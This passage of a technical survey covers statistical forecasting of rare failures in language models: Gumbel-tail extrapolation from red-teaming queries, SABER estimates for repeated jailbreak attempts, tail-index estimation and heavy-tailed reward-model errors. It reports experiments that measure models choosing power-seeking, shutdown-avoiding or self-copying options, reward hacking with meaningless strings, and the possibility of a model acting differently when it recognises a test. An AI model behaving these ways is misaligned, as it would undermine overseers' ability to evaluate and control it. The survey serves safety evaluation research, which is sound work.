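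Solving the equation of the line gives

$$-\log p_n = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a},$$

so every tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\log p_n$ by the same factor below 1. This is a power law, like those that describe how language models improve with more training.

Using a straight line amounts to assuming that the tail index of $\psi$ is 0. Jones and colleagues support this assumption by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. Here, $-\log p$ is the model's loss on the harmful text. Trying more queries and keeping the most dangerous one is also a kind of optimisation, so it might follow a similar law. The analogy makes the line plausible but doesn't prove it, so most of the support has to come from experiments.

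#### A worked forecast

Suppose that, in a test of several thousand queries, one query in 100 has a $p$ of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a $p$ of at least one in 10,000. The corresponding value of $-\log_{10} p$ falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line continues, this value falls by a third of its current size with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

| Queries | $-\log_{10} p$ of the 1-in-$n$ query | $p$ |
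|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Testers who had seen no harmful responses could thus forecast that the worst of a million queries would produce a harmful response about once in 15 attempts.

Small changes in the data can change the forecast substantially. If the 1-in-1,000 query had a $p$ of one in 20,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for a million queries would drop from 6.5% to 2.6%. The line also implies that $p_n$ approaches 100% as $n$ grows, reaching 45% at a billion queries. If no query can exceed, say, 5%, the forecast will eventually be far too high.

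### Three forecasts from one line

Jones and colleagues use the fitted line to forecast three quantities.

The *worst-query risk* is the highest $p$ among the $n$ queries in a deployment, and the forecast of it is $p_n$. The actual value depends partly on luck. Even if the line in the example were exactly right, the worst of a million queries would have a $p$ between 3.6% and 20% in nine out of ten deployments.

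The *behaviour frequency* is an exceedance probability, the share of queries whose $p$ is above a chosen level. To find it, testers read the line in the other direction, from the level to the share. In the example, about one query in 2.6 million has a $p$ above 10%, and about one in 2.4 billion has a $p$ above 50%.

The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful response when the model answers each of the $n$ queries once:

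$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

To forecast the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment, drawing ordinary queries from the test results and the rare, riskier ones from the fitted line. In the worked example, the top 1% of queries alone bring the average $p$ over all queries to about 1.3 in a million. Over a million queries, the chance of at least one harmful response is then 73%, although the worst single query is expected to have a $p$ of only 6.5%. In the paper's experiments too, the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was very dangerous.

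These forecasts extrapolate only how likely a specified kind of harmful response is, so someone has to judge separately how much damage it would do.

### The misuse experiments

The main experiments tested whether a model would reveal information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological agents. For each substance, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without refusing. They also wrote one sentence containing harmful information about each substance and calculated the probability that the tested model would respond with exactly that sentence. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both (the models before they were trained to act as assistants).

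They then split the queries into small evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and large deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They used the evaluation sets to forecast the worst query in the deployment sets, and compared the forecast with the measured value.

Jones and colleagues compared their Gumbel-tail method, which uses only the ten highest scores, with a log-normal baseline. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores in the evaluation set, so ordinary queries mostly determine the shape of its tail. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The last two rows come from an experiment on misaligned choices.

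| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

A minority of very bad forecasts must account for most of the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Of the worst-query forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the truth, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. These misses matter less than their size suggests, because an exact sentence is usually very improbable and the average absolute errors were all below 0.02. Confusing one in a trillion with one in a billion, for example, is a thousandfold error that would rarely change a decision.

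In their summary of the work, Jones and colleagues give a higher figure, 86% within a factor of ten, for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the Gumbel-tail method's average error from 2.0 to 1.3, while the log-normal error stayed between 2.3 and 2.4.

#### Which way the errors go

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time, and the log-normal forecasts 72%. Jones and colleagues point out that an unbiased method would be too low half the time. The right benchmark may be higher than half, because their forecast targets the level that one query in $n$ exceeds, and the actual worst of $n$ queries lies above that level 63% of the time. So the Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate risk, but not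 reliably enough to serve as a safety margin.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, trace this bias to the third step of the method. With 1,000 queries, that step treats the top score as a 1-in-1,001 event, but on a logarithmic scale the top score is on average as rare as a 1-in-1,780 event. The mismatch is smaller for the tenth-highest score, so the method makes scores appear to rise faster with rarity than they do, and the line overshoots. Other formulas for the shares can remove the bias but not the random error.

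#### Counting dangerous queries

To forecast behaviour frequency, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a single informative word in the target sentence, given the words before it. This probability is much higher than that of the whole sentence, so some queries exceeded levels between 10% and 90%. The researchers made forecasts only for levels that queries exceeded so rarely that an evaluation set would typically contain no such query.

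The Gumbel-tail method had its clearest advantage here. Its error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of six, while the log-normal forecasts were wrong by a factor of more than 4,000. When the log-normal method's bell curve slightly underestimates the highest values of $p$, it greatly underestimates how many queries lie above a high level. The log-normal error grew from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude even as the evaluation set increased from 100 to 1,000 queries.

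Averaging the Gumbel-tail forecasts from many random evaluation sets cut their error in half, to about 0.4. Much of the error in a single forecast therefore comes from which queries happened to be in the evaluation set. A developer with only one set cannot average forecasts this way.

#### Closer to a real harmful response

The probability of one exact sentence is a rough substitute for what testers care about, since a model can give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted how many contained the informative word anywhere. They excluded substances if a first sample already contained a query with $p$ above 50%.

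The average error for the worst query was 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest $p$ in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47. When a deployment query reached 50% but no evaluation query had, the method forecast a value above 50% three times out of four.

This is the most encouraging result in the paper, but the error was low partly because most of the values in question were fairly large probabilities. There is less room for a tenfold error between 10% and 100% than between one in a trillion and one in a billion. The deployment sets were also smaller, with at most 10,000 queries. A hundred responses per query add up to a million responses per substance, so wider use of the method depends on estimating $p$ with less computation.

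### The experiment on misaligned choices

The method doesn't require an attacker. Another experiment varied the system prompt, using about 100,000 prompts that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for assistants in different fields, such as sales or medicine, and in different tones.

The tested model, also Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then answered 41 two-option questions about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown and 33 about copying itself or important information elsewhere. One of the power-seeking questions asked whether it would rather analyse a government agency's existing policies or create new ones, and creating new ones counted as the misaligned option. Here $p$ is the probability of choosing the misaligned option.

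Forecasts for the worst system prompt had an average absolute error of 0.05, or five percentage points, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal baseline. But many of these forecasts were unnecessary, because the evaluation set already contained a system prompt under which the model preferred the misaligned option. When the set contained no such prompt, the advantage was smaller, with an error of 0.14 compared with 0.18 for the baseline.

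Jones and colleagues also combined the answers to ten questions at a time, which gives a broader measure of a tendency than any single question. On these combined measures, the log-normal method had a slightly lower absolute error than the Gumbel-tail method (0.06 against 0.07), but its forecasts were still too low about 80% of the time, compared with 22% for the Gumbel-tail method. The questions were artificial, and a model's choice between two written options might not match what it would do with real tools and an open-ended task.

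Forecasts can also help testers decide how to spend their budget. Jones and colleagues compared a cheap model and an expensive one as writers of test queries, and used small samples to predict which would find the more dangerous query for the same money. The predictions were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, accuracy rose to 79%.

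### How far these results carry

The largest deployments in these experiments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the evaluation sets, while going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion in real use is a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale because it requires only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But nobody has measured actual failure rates over such a range, and a slight bend in the tail that has little effect on forecasts over two or three powers of ten can matter over six.

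Ten data points are also very few. Even if the tail is exactly straight, the best possible estimate of its slope from ten scores has a standard error of about a third of the slope's value. In the worked example, a slope that is off by a third would change the forecast for a million queries from 6.5% to either 1.7% or 16%, depending on the direction of the error. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to be made.

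The experiments also used evaluation and deployment queries from the same population, so they test a change in the number of queries but not in their kind. Attackers who adjust to the model, or customers who find new uses for it, would produce queries that the evaluation set does not represent.

The exact target sentences are another weakness, one that Angell and colleagues set out to fix. They estimate the probability of any response that a judge would call harmful, using a cheaper method than plain sampling. As a test, they split 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests at random, with 30% for evaluation and 70% as unseen queries. If $F(t)$ is the share of queries with a $p$ of at most $t$, the chance that the worst of $n$ new queries exceeds $t$ is

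$$1 - F(t)^n .$$

The evaluation set gave reliable estimates of this chance, but the test was fairly easy because the unseen set was only 2.3 times as large and most requests probably had rewordings in both sets. Angell and colleagues also used the observed $F$ without fitting a tail, so if no evaluation query exceeds $t$, the observed $F(t)$ is 1 and the estimate is zero for any number of new queries. Forecasting a level that no query has reached still requires a fitted tail like the one Jones and colleagues use, and the better estimates of $p$ could go into that fit.

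### A later test on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the Gumbel-tail forecast on real messages that people had sent to a chatbot. They used 85,601 prompts that the dataset's moderation records marked as toxic and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They defined $p$ as the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word.

For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the actual probability for the worst prompt was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model (median over 200 random draws). Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

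These figures may understate how well the method works in practice, because they come from the least favourable deployment size for each model and from evaluation sets of only 44 prompts. The ten highest scores in such a set are nearly a quarter of the sample, which is hardly a tail. In a separate analysis of one small Qwen model, with 5,000 prompts for the fit and 50,000 to forecast, forecasts of a similar score were slightly too high on average. Still, the underestimates on real prompts show that the method does not always err on the side of caution, as it tended to in the 2025 experiments.

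The forecast assumes that the tail stays straight all the way to the deployment size and that the evaluation set includes the kinds of query that will turn out worst. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the errors to failures of these assumptions. The second can fail even when the evaluation and deployment queries come from the same population. Suppose the model handles one kind of prompt very badly, and one prompt in 100 million is of that kind. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. The line would describe the other prompts correctly but would not account for these.

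Fitting the line differently cannot recover information that the evaluation set lacks, so Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tune the model to make the forecast more accurate. In an artificial task in which a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model reduced it by a factor of 3.2. They warn that this training may lower a model's measured score without making it safer, and recommend checking the model with measurements not used in the training.

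### SABER and repeated attempts

Jones and colleagues forecast what happens as a model receives more and more different queries. An attacker may instead keep trying the same few requests. The relevant measure is then $S_k$, the expected share of requests that draw at least one harmful response when each is tried $k$ times.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast $S_k$ with a method called SABER. They assume that the values of $p$ across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here $r$ and $s$. For large $k$, the share of requests that have not yet drawn a harmful response is then approximately

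$$1 - S_k \approx \frac{\Gamma(r+s)}{\Gamma(s)}\, k^{-r},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Dividing this formula at two values of $k$ removes the constant. If testers have measured $S_{100}$, they can forecast

$$1 - S_{1000} \approx (1 - S_{100}) \left(\frac{100}{1000}\right)^{r}.$$

For example, if 80% of requests have drawn a harmful response after 100 attempts and $r$ is 0.3, the remaining 20% falls to 10% after 1,000 attempts, so the forecast is 90%. The parameter $r$ describes how many requests have a $p$ close to zero, since those take the most attempts to draw a harmful response. SABER therefore depends on the safest requests, unlike the Gumbel-tail method, which depends on the most dangerous ones.

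Feng and colleagues estimate $r$ and $s$ from the number of harmful responses to each request. They compare SABER with a simpler calculation that takes the observed failure rate of each request as its true $p$, so it treats every request without a failure as permanently safe. A request with a $p$ of 1 in 500 has an 82% chance of producing no failures in 100 attempts, but only a 14% chance of producing none in 1,000.

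The comparison of SABER with the simpler calculation used 159 harmful requests, three automated attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges, which makes twelve settings. When 100 attempts per request were used to forecast the result of 1,000 attempts, SABER was off by 1.66 percentage points on average and the simpler calculation by 12.04. In one setting, the true share was 75.2%, while SABER forecast 74.3% and the simpler calculation 63.4%. SABER's largest error was about six points. With only 40 of the 159 requests, its average error rose to 2.9 points.

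The ranking of attacks, like that of models, can depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method succeeded less often than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

SABER's errors are much smaller than the Gumbel-tail method's, but its task was easier. The forecasts covered only a tenfold increase in attempts on the same requests, and harmful responses were common. After 1,000 attempts, the true share was between 72% and 100% in every setting. The experiment shows that SABER can predict how quickly a known weakness spreads to more requests, but it does not test whether the method can forecast a failure from data with no failures.

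The Beta assumption is also open to doubt. Feng and colleagues report that a goodness-of-fit check on their own data supported it, but *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applied the method to other results and found that no single Beta distribution fit them, because some requests failed on almost every attempt and many others failed rarely or never in 100 attempts. Fitting those results required adding a group of requests with a $p$ of exactly zero.

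The forecast depends heavily on whether such a group exists. Under a plain Beta distribution, every request draws a harmful response if someone tries often enough, whereas with a group at zero, $S_k$ levels off below 100%. A test of 100 attempts can hardly distinguish these cases, because a request with a $p$ of 1 in 10,000 has a 99% chance of producing no harmful response in 100 attempts, though it is almost certain to produce at least one in 100,000.

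## When can a fitted tail be trusted?

Jones and colleagues assumed a tail index of 0 for their transformed scores. Analysts who fit a generalised Pareto distribution usually estimate the index from the data instead. An error in the index distorts expected shortfall more than it distorts a quantile.

Let $\zeta$ be the share of outcomes above the threshold $u$. Setting the fitted exceedance probability equal to $1-\alpha$ and solving for the level gives the quantile:

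$$q_\alpha = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\zeta}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right].$$

Expected shortfall follows from a property that Belzile and Davison (2026) describe in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*. Above any higher threshold $v$, the excesses again follow a generalised Pareto distribution, with the same tail index and a scale of $\sigma + \xi(v-u)$. Their mean is that scale divided by $1-\xi$. Putting the threshold at the quantile gives

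$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha = q_\alpha + \frac{\sigma + \xi(q_\alpha - u)}{1-\xi}, \qquad \xi < 1 .$$

Suppose 5% of outcomes exceed a threshold of 10, and the scale $\sigma$ is 5.

| Tail index | Expected shortfall, worst 5% | 99.9% quantile | Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 30 | 35 |
| 0.3 | 17 | 47 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 71 | 141 |

Raising the tail index from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the expected shortfall of the worst 5% by only 17%, but it doubles that of the worst 0.1%. A test of 2,000 responses has 100 responses in the worst 5% and two in the worst 0.1%, so the test provides the least data about the part of the tail that depends most on the index.

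A tail index $\xi$ estimated from $n$ exceedances has a standard error of about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$. If the true index is 0.3 and there are 100 exceedances, 95% of estimates fall between about 0.05 and 0.55. Over that range, with the scale held at 5, the estimated expected shortfall of the worst 0.1% would vary from 38 to 178.

### Five checks fixed in advance

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, asked whether the tail index can distinguish language models that have similar means and similar expected shortfalls. Four open-weight models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo) each completed 30,000 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and the Detoxify classifier scored every completion for toxicity. Before these runs, Zhou set five checks for any pair of models:

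1. The means are similar: the 95% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely within ±0.10.
2. The expected shortfalls of the worst 10% are similar: the interval for their difference lies entirely within ±0.20.
3. Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
4. A goodness-of-fit test does not reject the generalised Pareto distribution for either model.
5. Neither estimated tail index changes by 0.05 or more when the threshold moves two percentage points up or down.

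A pair that passes all five checks counts as having different tail indices only if the two confidence intervals do not overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10. Zhou's similarity checks require positive evidence of similarity. A nonsignificant difference in means is not enough, because a small test can miss a large difference.

### A gap that disappeared with more data

In a pilot, Zhou tested Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 prompts, with and without random noise added to the numerical representation of its input. The estimated tail index was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, a gap of 0.28, and the fits passed the goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts per condition, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a gap of 0.009.

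The pilot had only 100 scores above the 95% quantile in each condition, so it would have failed the sample-size check. With so few scores, the standard error of the difference between the two estimates is about 0.26, and chance alone often produces a gap of 0.28.

Zhou also gives a formula for the number of exceedances each model needs:

$$n \ge \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(1+\bar\xi)^2}{(\Delta\xi)^2},$$

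where $\Delta\xi$ is the gap to detect and $\bar\xi$ the average of the two indices. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The table assumes an average index of 0 and a threshold at the 95% quantile.

| Gap in tail index | Exceedances per model | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 |
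| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |

Heavier tails need more data. At an average index of 0.3, detecting a gap of 0.10 takes about 2,650 exceedances, or 53,000 prompts per model. By the same formula, a test the size of *SHARP*, with about 45 responses in the worst 5%, could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.6 or more.

These numbers are minimums, because Zhou's rule is stricter than the standard test behind the formula. In simulations with about 1,500 exceedances per model, a true gap of 0.10 passed the rule only about 46% of the time, because roughly half of the estimated gaps fell below the required 0.10. A true gap of 0.15 passed 90% of the time.

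### Heavy tails created by a ceiling

When Zhou fitted the raw Detoxify scores above the 95% quantile, the tail indices ranged from 0.91 for Qwen2.5-3B to 1.21 for Mistral-Nemo. An index above 1 implies an infinite mean, which is impossible because Detoxify scores lie between 0 and 1. Raising the threshold to the 99% quantile changed Mistral-Nemo's index from 1.21 to −1.01.

The ceiling explains both results. Qwen's mean score was only about 0.003, so scores near 1 look like enormous outliers when the threshold is low. Above Mistral-Nemo's 99% quantile, 14% of the scores were over 0.9, and this clustering near the ceiling pushed the estimate towards −1. The goodness-of-fit test rejected three of the four fits at the lower threshold.

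Zhou removed the ceiling by converting each score $s$ to its log-odds, $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. On this scale, with the threshold at the 99% quantile, all four fits passed the test. Their tail indices ranged from −0.18 to −0.004, so the tails no longer appeared heavy.

However, the tails are light only on the log-odds scale. If log-odds have an exponential tail with scale $\sigma$, the odds have a Pareto tail with index $\sigma$. Choosing between the scales requires knowing which one tracks damage, and perhaps neither does. Zhou quotes three Mistral-Nemo completions with scores between 0.995 and 0.998: a violent threat in a story, a football fan's rant and a quoted argument. Detoxify's score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, so a tail fitted to it describes the classifier's confidence more than the severity of the harm.

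### One threshold out of five

Zhou used log-odds to compare all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the 95% to the 99% quantile. At the 97% quantile, the tail indices of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B differed by 0.139, their confidence intervals did not overlap, and the two models passed every check except stability. No pair succeeded at any other threshold.

One spurious success in thirty comparisons is unsurprising. Qwen's estimate also depended heavily on the threshold, and its standard deviation over a wider range of thresholds was 0.168, more than the supposed gap between the models. Someone who had fitted the tail only at the 97% quantile could have reported in good faith that the difference was real.

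### The verdict and its limits

No pair of models passed the whole protocol. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar enough in both mean and expected shortfall to compare. Their tail indices differed by 0.095 at the 99% quantile, the threshold Zhou used for the final verdict. That difference was just under the required 0.10, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Zhou interprets this as no detected effect in the one comparable pair, which is not evidence that no effect exists.

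The evidence for "no difference" is even weaker. Zhou chose the 99% quantile after seeing where the distribution fitted well, and this threshold leaves only about 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the protocol's minimum of 500. The stability check works in only one direction at 99%, because the threshold can't be raised by two percentage points. With 300 exceedances, the sample-size formula gives a detectable gap of about 0.23. The true gap between the two models could plausibly be zero or 0.25.

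Nobody has yet shown the protocol passing a true effect on real data. In the simulations, it wrongly passed at most 4% of pairs with identical tail indices, but the simulated scores followed a generalised Pareto distribution exactly, and real scores do so only approximately. The study is therefore good evidence that tail-index claims need these checks, but it provides little evidence about whether language models differ in tail shape. Where the index adds nothing, Zhou recommends the methods of Nitsure and colleagues, which don't require one.

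### Choosing the threshold

The generalised Pareto distribution is exact only in the limit, as the threshold rises. A low threshold gives plenty of data, but many of the scores are ordinary ones whose distribution has a different shape, which biases the forecast. Raising the threshold reduces the bias but leaves fewer scores, so the estimate varies more from sample to sample. Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 ways of making this trade-off and found none entirely satisfactory. Most data have no "correct threshold" because the ordinary range merges gradually into the tail.

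Most of the methods were applied to summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016 to estimate the daily total that occurs once in 100 years. The methods that fit a generalised Pareto distribution by maximum likelihood or a Bayesian equivalent gave thresholds from 14 mm (663 exceedances) to 53 mm (34 exceedances). Their tail indices ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but their 100-year estimates were all between 108 and 125 mm. Another family of methods, mostly built on the Hill estimator (which assumes a positive tail index), gave estimates from 48 to 348 mm.

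The stability of the first group is encouraging, because the scale and the tail index partly compensate for each other when the threshold changes. But forecasts of AI failures need more caution than forecasts of rainfall. The Padua record covers 139 summers, so a 100-year event is within the range of the data, whereas AI testers want to forecast events hundreds or thousands of times rarer than any a test can contain.

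A fitted tail can match the data well and still be wrong far beyond them. The bell curve has a limiting tail index of 0, but it approaches that limit so slowly that fits to real samples give a negative index. Just above the curve's 95% quantile, the best approximation has an index of about −0.20 and therefore a hard maximum, at 4.0 standard deviations above the mean. A true bell curve exceeds that level about once in 37,000 draws. Someone who fitted this tail to a few thousand scores would see nothing wrong with it and conclude that scores above the maximum were impossible.

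Belzile and Davison advise keeping at least about 20 exceedances and using a smaller share of the data as the sample grows, rather than a fixed share such as the top 5%. They also recommend checking that the forecast itself is stable, since people rarely want to know the tail index. They warn that standard goodness-of-fit tests assume unrounded data. An AI judge that grades on a five-point scale produces almost entirely tied scores, so testers would need a finer score or the per-query harm probability before fitting a tail.

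### A forecast checked against the full data

Image search is a rare case where researchers could compare a fitted tail with the truth. In *Web Scale on a Budget*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) predicted how well five models would find a matching image among up to 100 million irrelevant ones. When no irrelevant image in a 5% sample outscored the true match, they fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the sample's highest scores and extended it to the match's score to estimate the chance that an irrelevant image would rank higher.

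On the main benchmark, the predicted accuracy scores, which run from 0 to 1, were off by 0.005 on average. Using the sample's accuracy as the prediction overestimated the score by 0.08 to 0.13. Counting the irrelevant images that outscored the match, without fitting a tail, overestimated it by 0.037 to 0.068, because this method assumes that a match no sampled image outscored will never be outscored.

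The conditions were favourable because the similarity scores were continuous and the sample was drawn at random from the full collection, which was only 20 times as large. Averaging over many queries also lets some individual errors cancel. Meivar and Avidan caution that a badly fitting tail could err in either direction.

### Heavy-tailed errors in reward models

Tail shape already matters during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model is imperfect, so developers usually penalise the language model for moving far from its original behaviour. They measure this distance by KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the model's responses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Some trained models then receive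 an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, while being no more useful than it.

To see why, suppose the trained model produces responses with a reward of $t$ or more with probability $10/t$, which adds about 10 to the average reward. The KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{10}{t}\,\log\frac{10/t}{P(X > t)},$$

where $P(X>t)$ is the original model's chance of such a response. If that chance is $1/t^2$, the cost is about 0.09 at $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.0002 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. If the chance is $e^{-t}$, the cost stays near 10 however large $t$ becomes. A heavy tail makes extreme rewards cheap to exploit.

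If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty leads to arbitrarily high true quality. Kwa and colleagues think real errors are probably not independent. They also count any tail heavier than every exponential as heavy, including that of the log-normal distribution, whose tail index is 0. An estimated index near 0 therefore does not rule out heavy-tailed errors.

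Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found mostly evidence of light tails. One model, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with extreme rewards. Using the highest-scoring one in 1% of responses would have required about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

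Later work shows that the tail can change once training begins to exploit the reward model. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) accept that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They trained a small Qwen model to find strings of text fragments, often meaningless, that a reward model scored highly. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail. The score from the reward model used in training kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell.

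Replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more, reduced the heavy tail and prevented the fall. At the orders used, Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence, so the same penalty weight restrains the model more, which may explain part of the benefit. The separate score came from another reward model, not from people. Still, the experiment shows why a tail measured on ordinary responses may not describe the responses that training makes more likely.

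Light tails do not guarantee safety either. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) study best-of-N sampling, where a system generates $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. Suppose correct answers have a higher average reward than wrong ones, but the rewards of wrong answers vary more, and both follow bell curves. Correct answers then tend to win when $N$ is small and wrong ones when it is large. The change comes near the value of $N^\star$ given by

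$$\log N^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^{2},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations for correct ($c$) and wrong ($w$) answers. With means 1 apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, it comes at about 260 answers. Both tails have an index of 0, so comparing indices would not have predicted the reversal.

### Failures with a different cause

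A similar change can happen in the tail of a harm score. Suppose harm in ordinary conversations exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, but one conversation in 10,000 triggers a different kind of failure, whose harm exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x/5}$. Overall,

$$P(X > x) \approx e^{-x} + 0.0001\,e^{-x/5}.$$

Ordinary conversations produce most of the harm scores up to about 11.5, and the rare failure produces most of the higher ones. A test of 10,000 conversations contains one rare failure on average, and its score will usually be lower than the highest ordinary score. The fitted tail would therefore look like an excellent fit, but it would put the probability of a score above 20 at about two in a billion, when the true probability is nearly 900 times higher.

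The mixture is sometimes visible in the highest-scoring completions. When Zhou rescored the completions by how improbable they were under a Qwen model, the generalised Pareto distribution failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model. Those with the highest scores included a stray end marker, a piece of JavaScript and some odd formatting instructions, which have little in common with ordinary prose or with one another.

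Tails can also differ from prompt to prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated the upper tail of reward scores separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses each, and found a wide range of shapes. The paper warns that the estimates are noisy with fewer than 50 responses and can be distorted when scores form several clusters. Fitting one tail to a whole set of prompts hides this variation, and the prompts with the heaviest tails may eventually produce most of the extreme scores.

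If testers can identify the different mechanisms, they can estimate each one separately and combine them:

$$P(X > t) = \sum_k w_k\, P(X > t \mid k),$$

where $w_k$ is the share of conversations in which mechanism $k$ operates. For a known mechanism, they may be able to trigger it deliberately and measure how bad the results are. That gives the second factor but not $w_k$, which depends on real use.

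Extrapolation cannot account for a mechanism that is missing from the data. A tail fitted to decades of storm waves can be used to forecast a larger storm, but it contains no information about tsunamis. Similarly, a tail fitted to a chatbot's answers cannot be used to forecast what happens when the model gains access to a bank account, or when it behaves differently because it recognises a test. More data of the same kind would narrow the forecast's confidence interval, but the forecast still would not account for either case.

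## How many tests does a rare failure demand?

Instead of relying on a fitted tail, testers can run more tests. This avoids assumptions about the tail's shape, but a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests.

Suppose every test fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. If a failure rate would make that chance smaller than 5%, testers who see no failures can rule the rate out with 95% confidence. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

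$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 0.3%. Bringing the limit down to one in a million takes three million clean tests.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Tests for 95% confidence if one fails |
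|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion |

Extra confidence is cheap by comparison. Going from 95% to 99% takes only about half as many tests again.

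The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that the model is safe. A model with a failure rate of exactly one in a million queries would pass all three million tests 5% of the time. If a developer retrains after every failed test and starts again, and none of the new versions is any better, the chance that at least one of 14 versions passes is 51%.

### Expected failures and the chance of at least one

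At a failure rate of one in a million, a million queries produce one failure on average. The chance of at least one failure is lower:

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 63\%.$$

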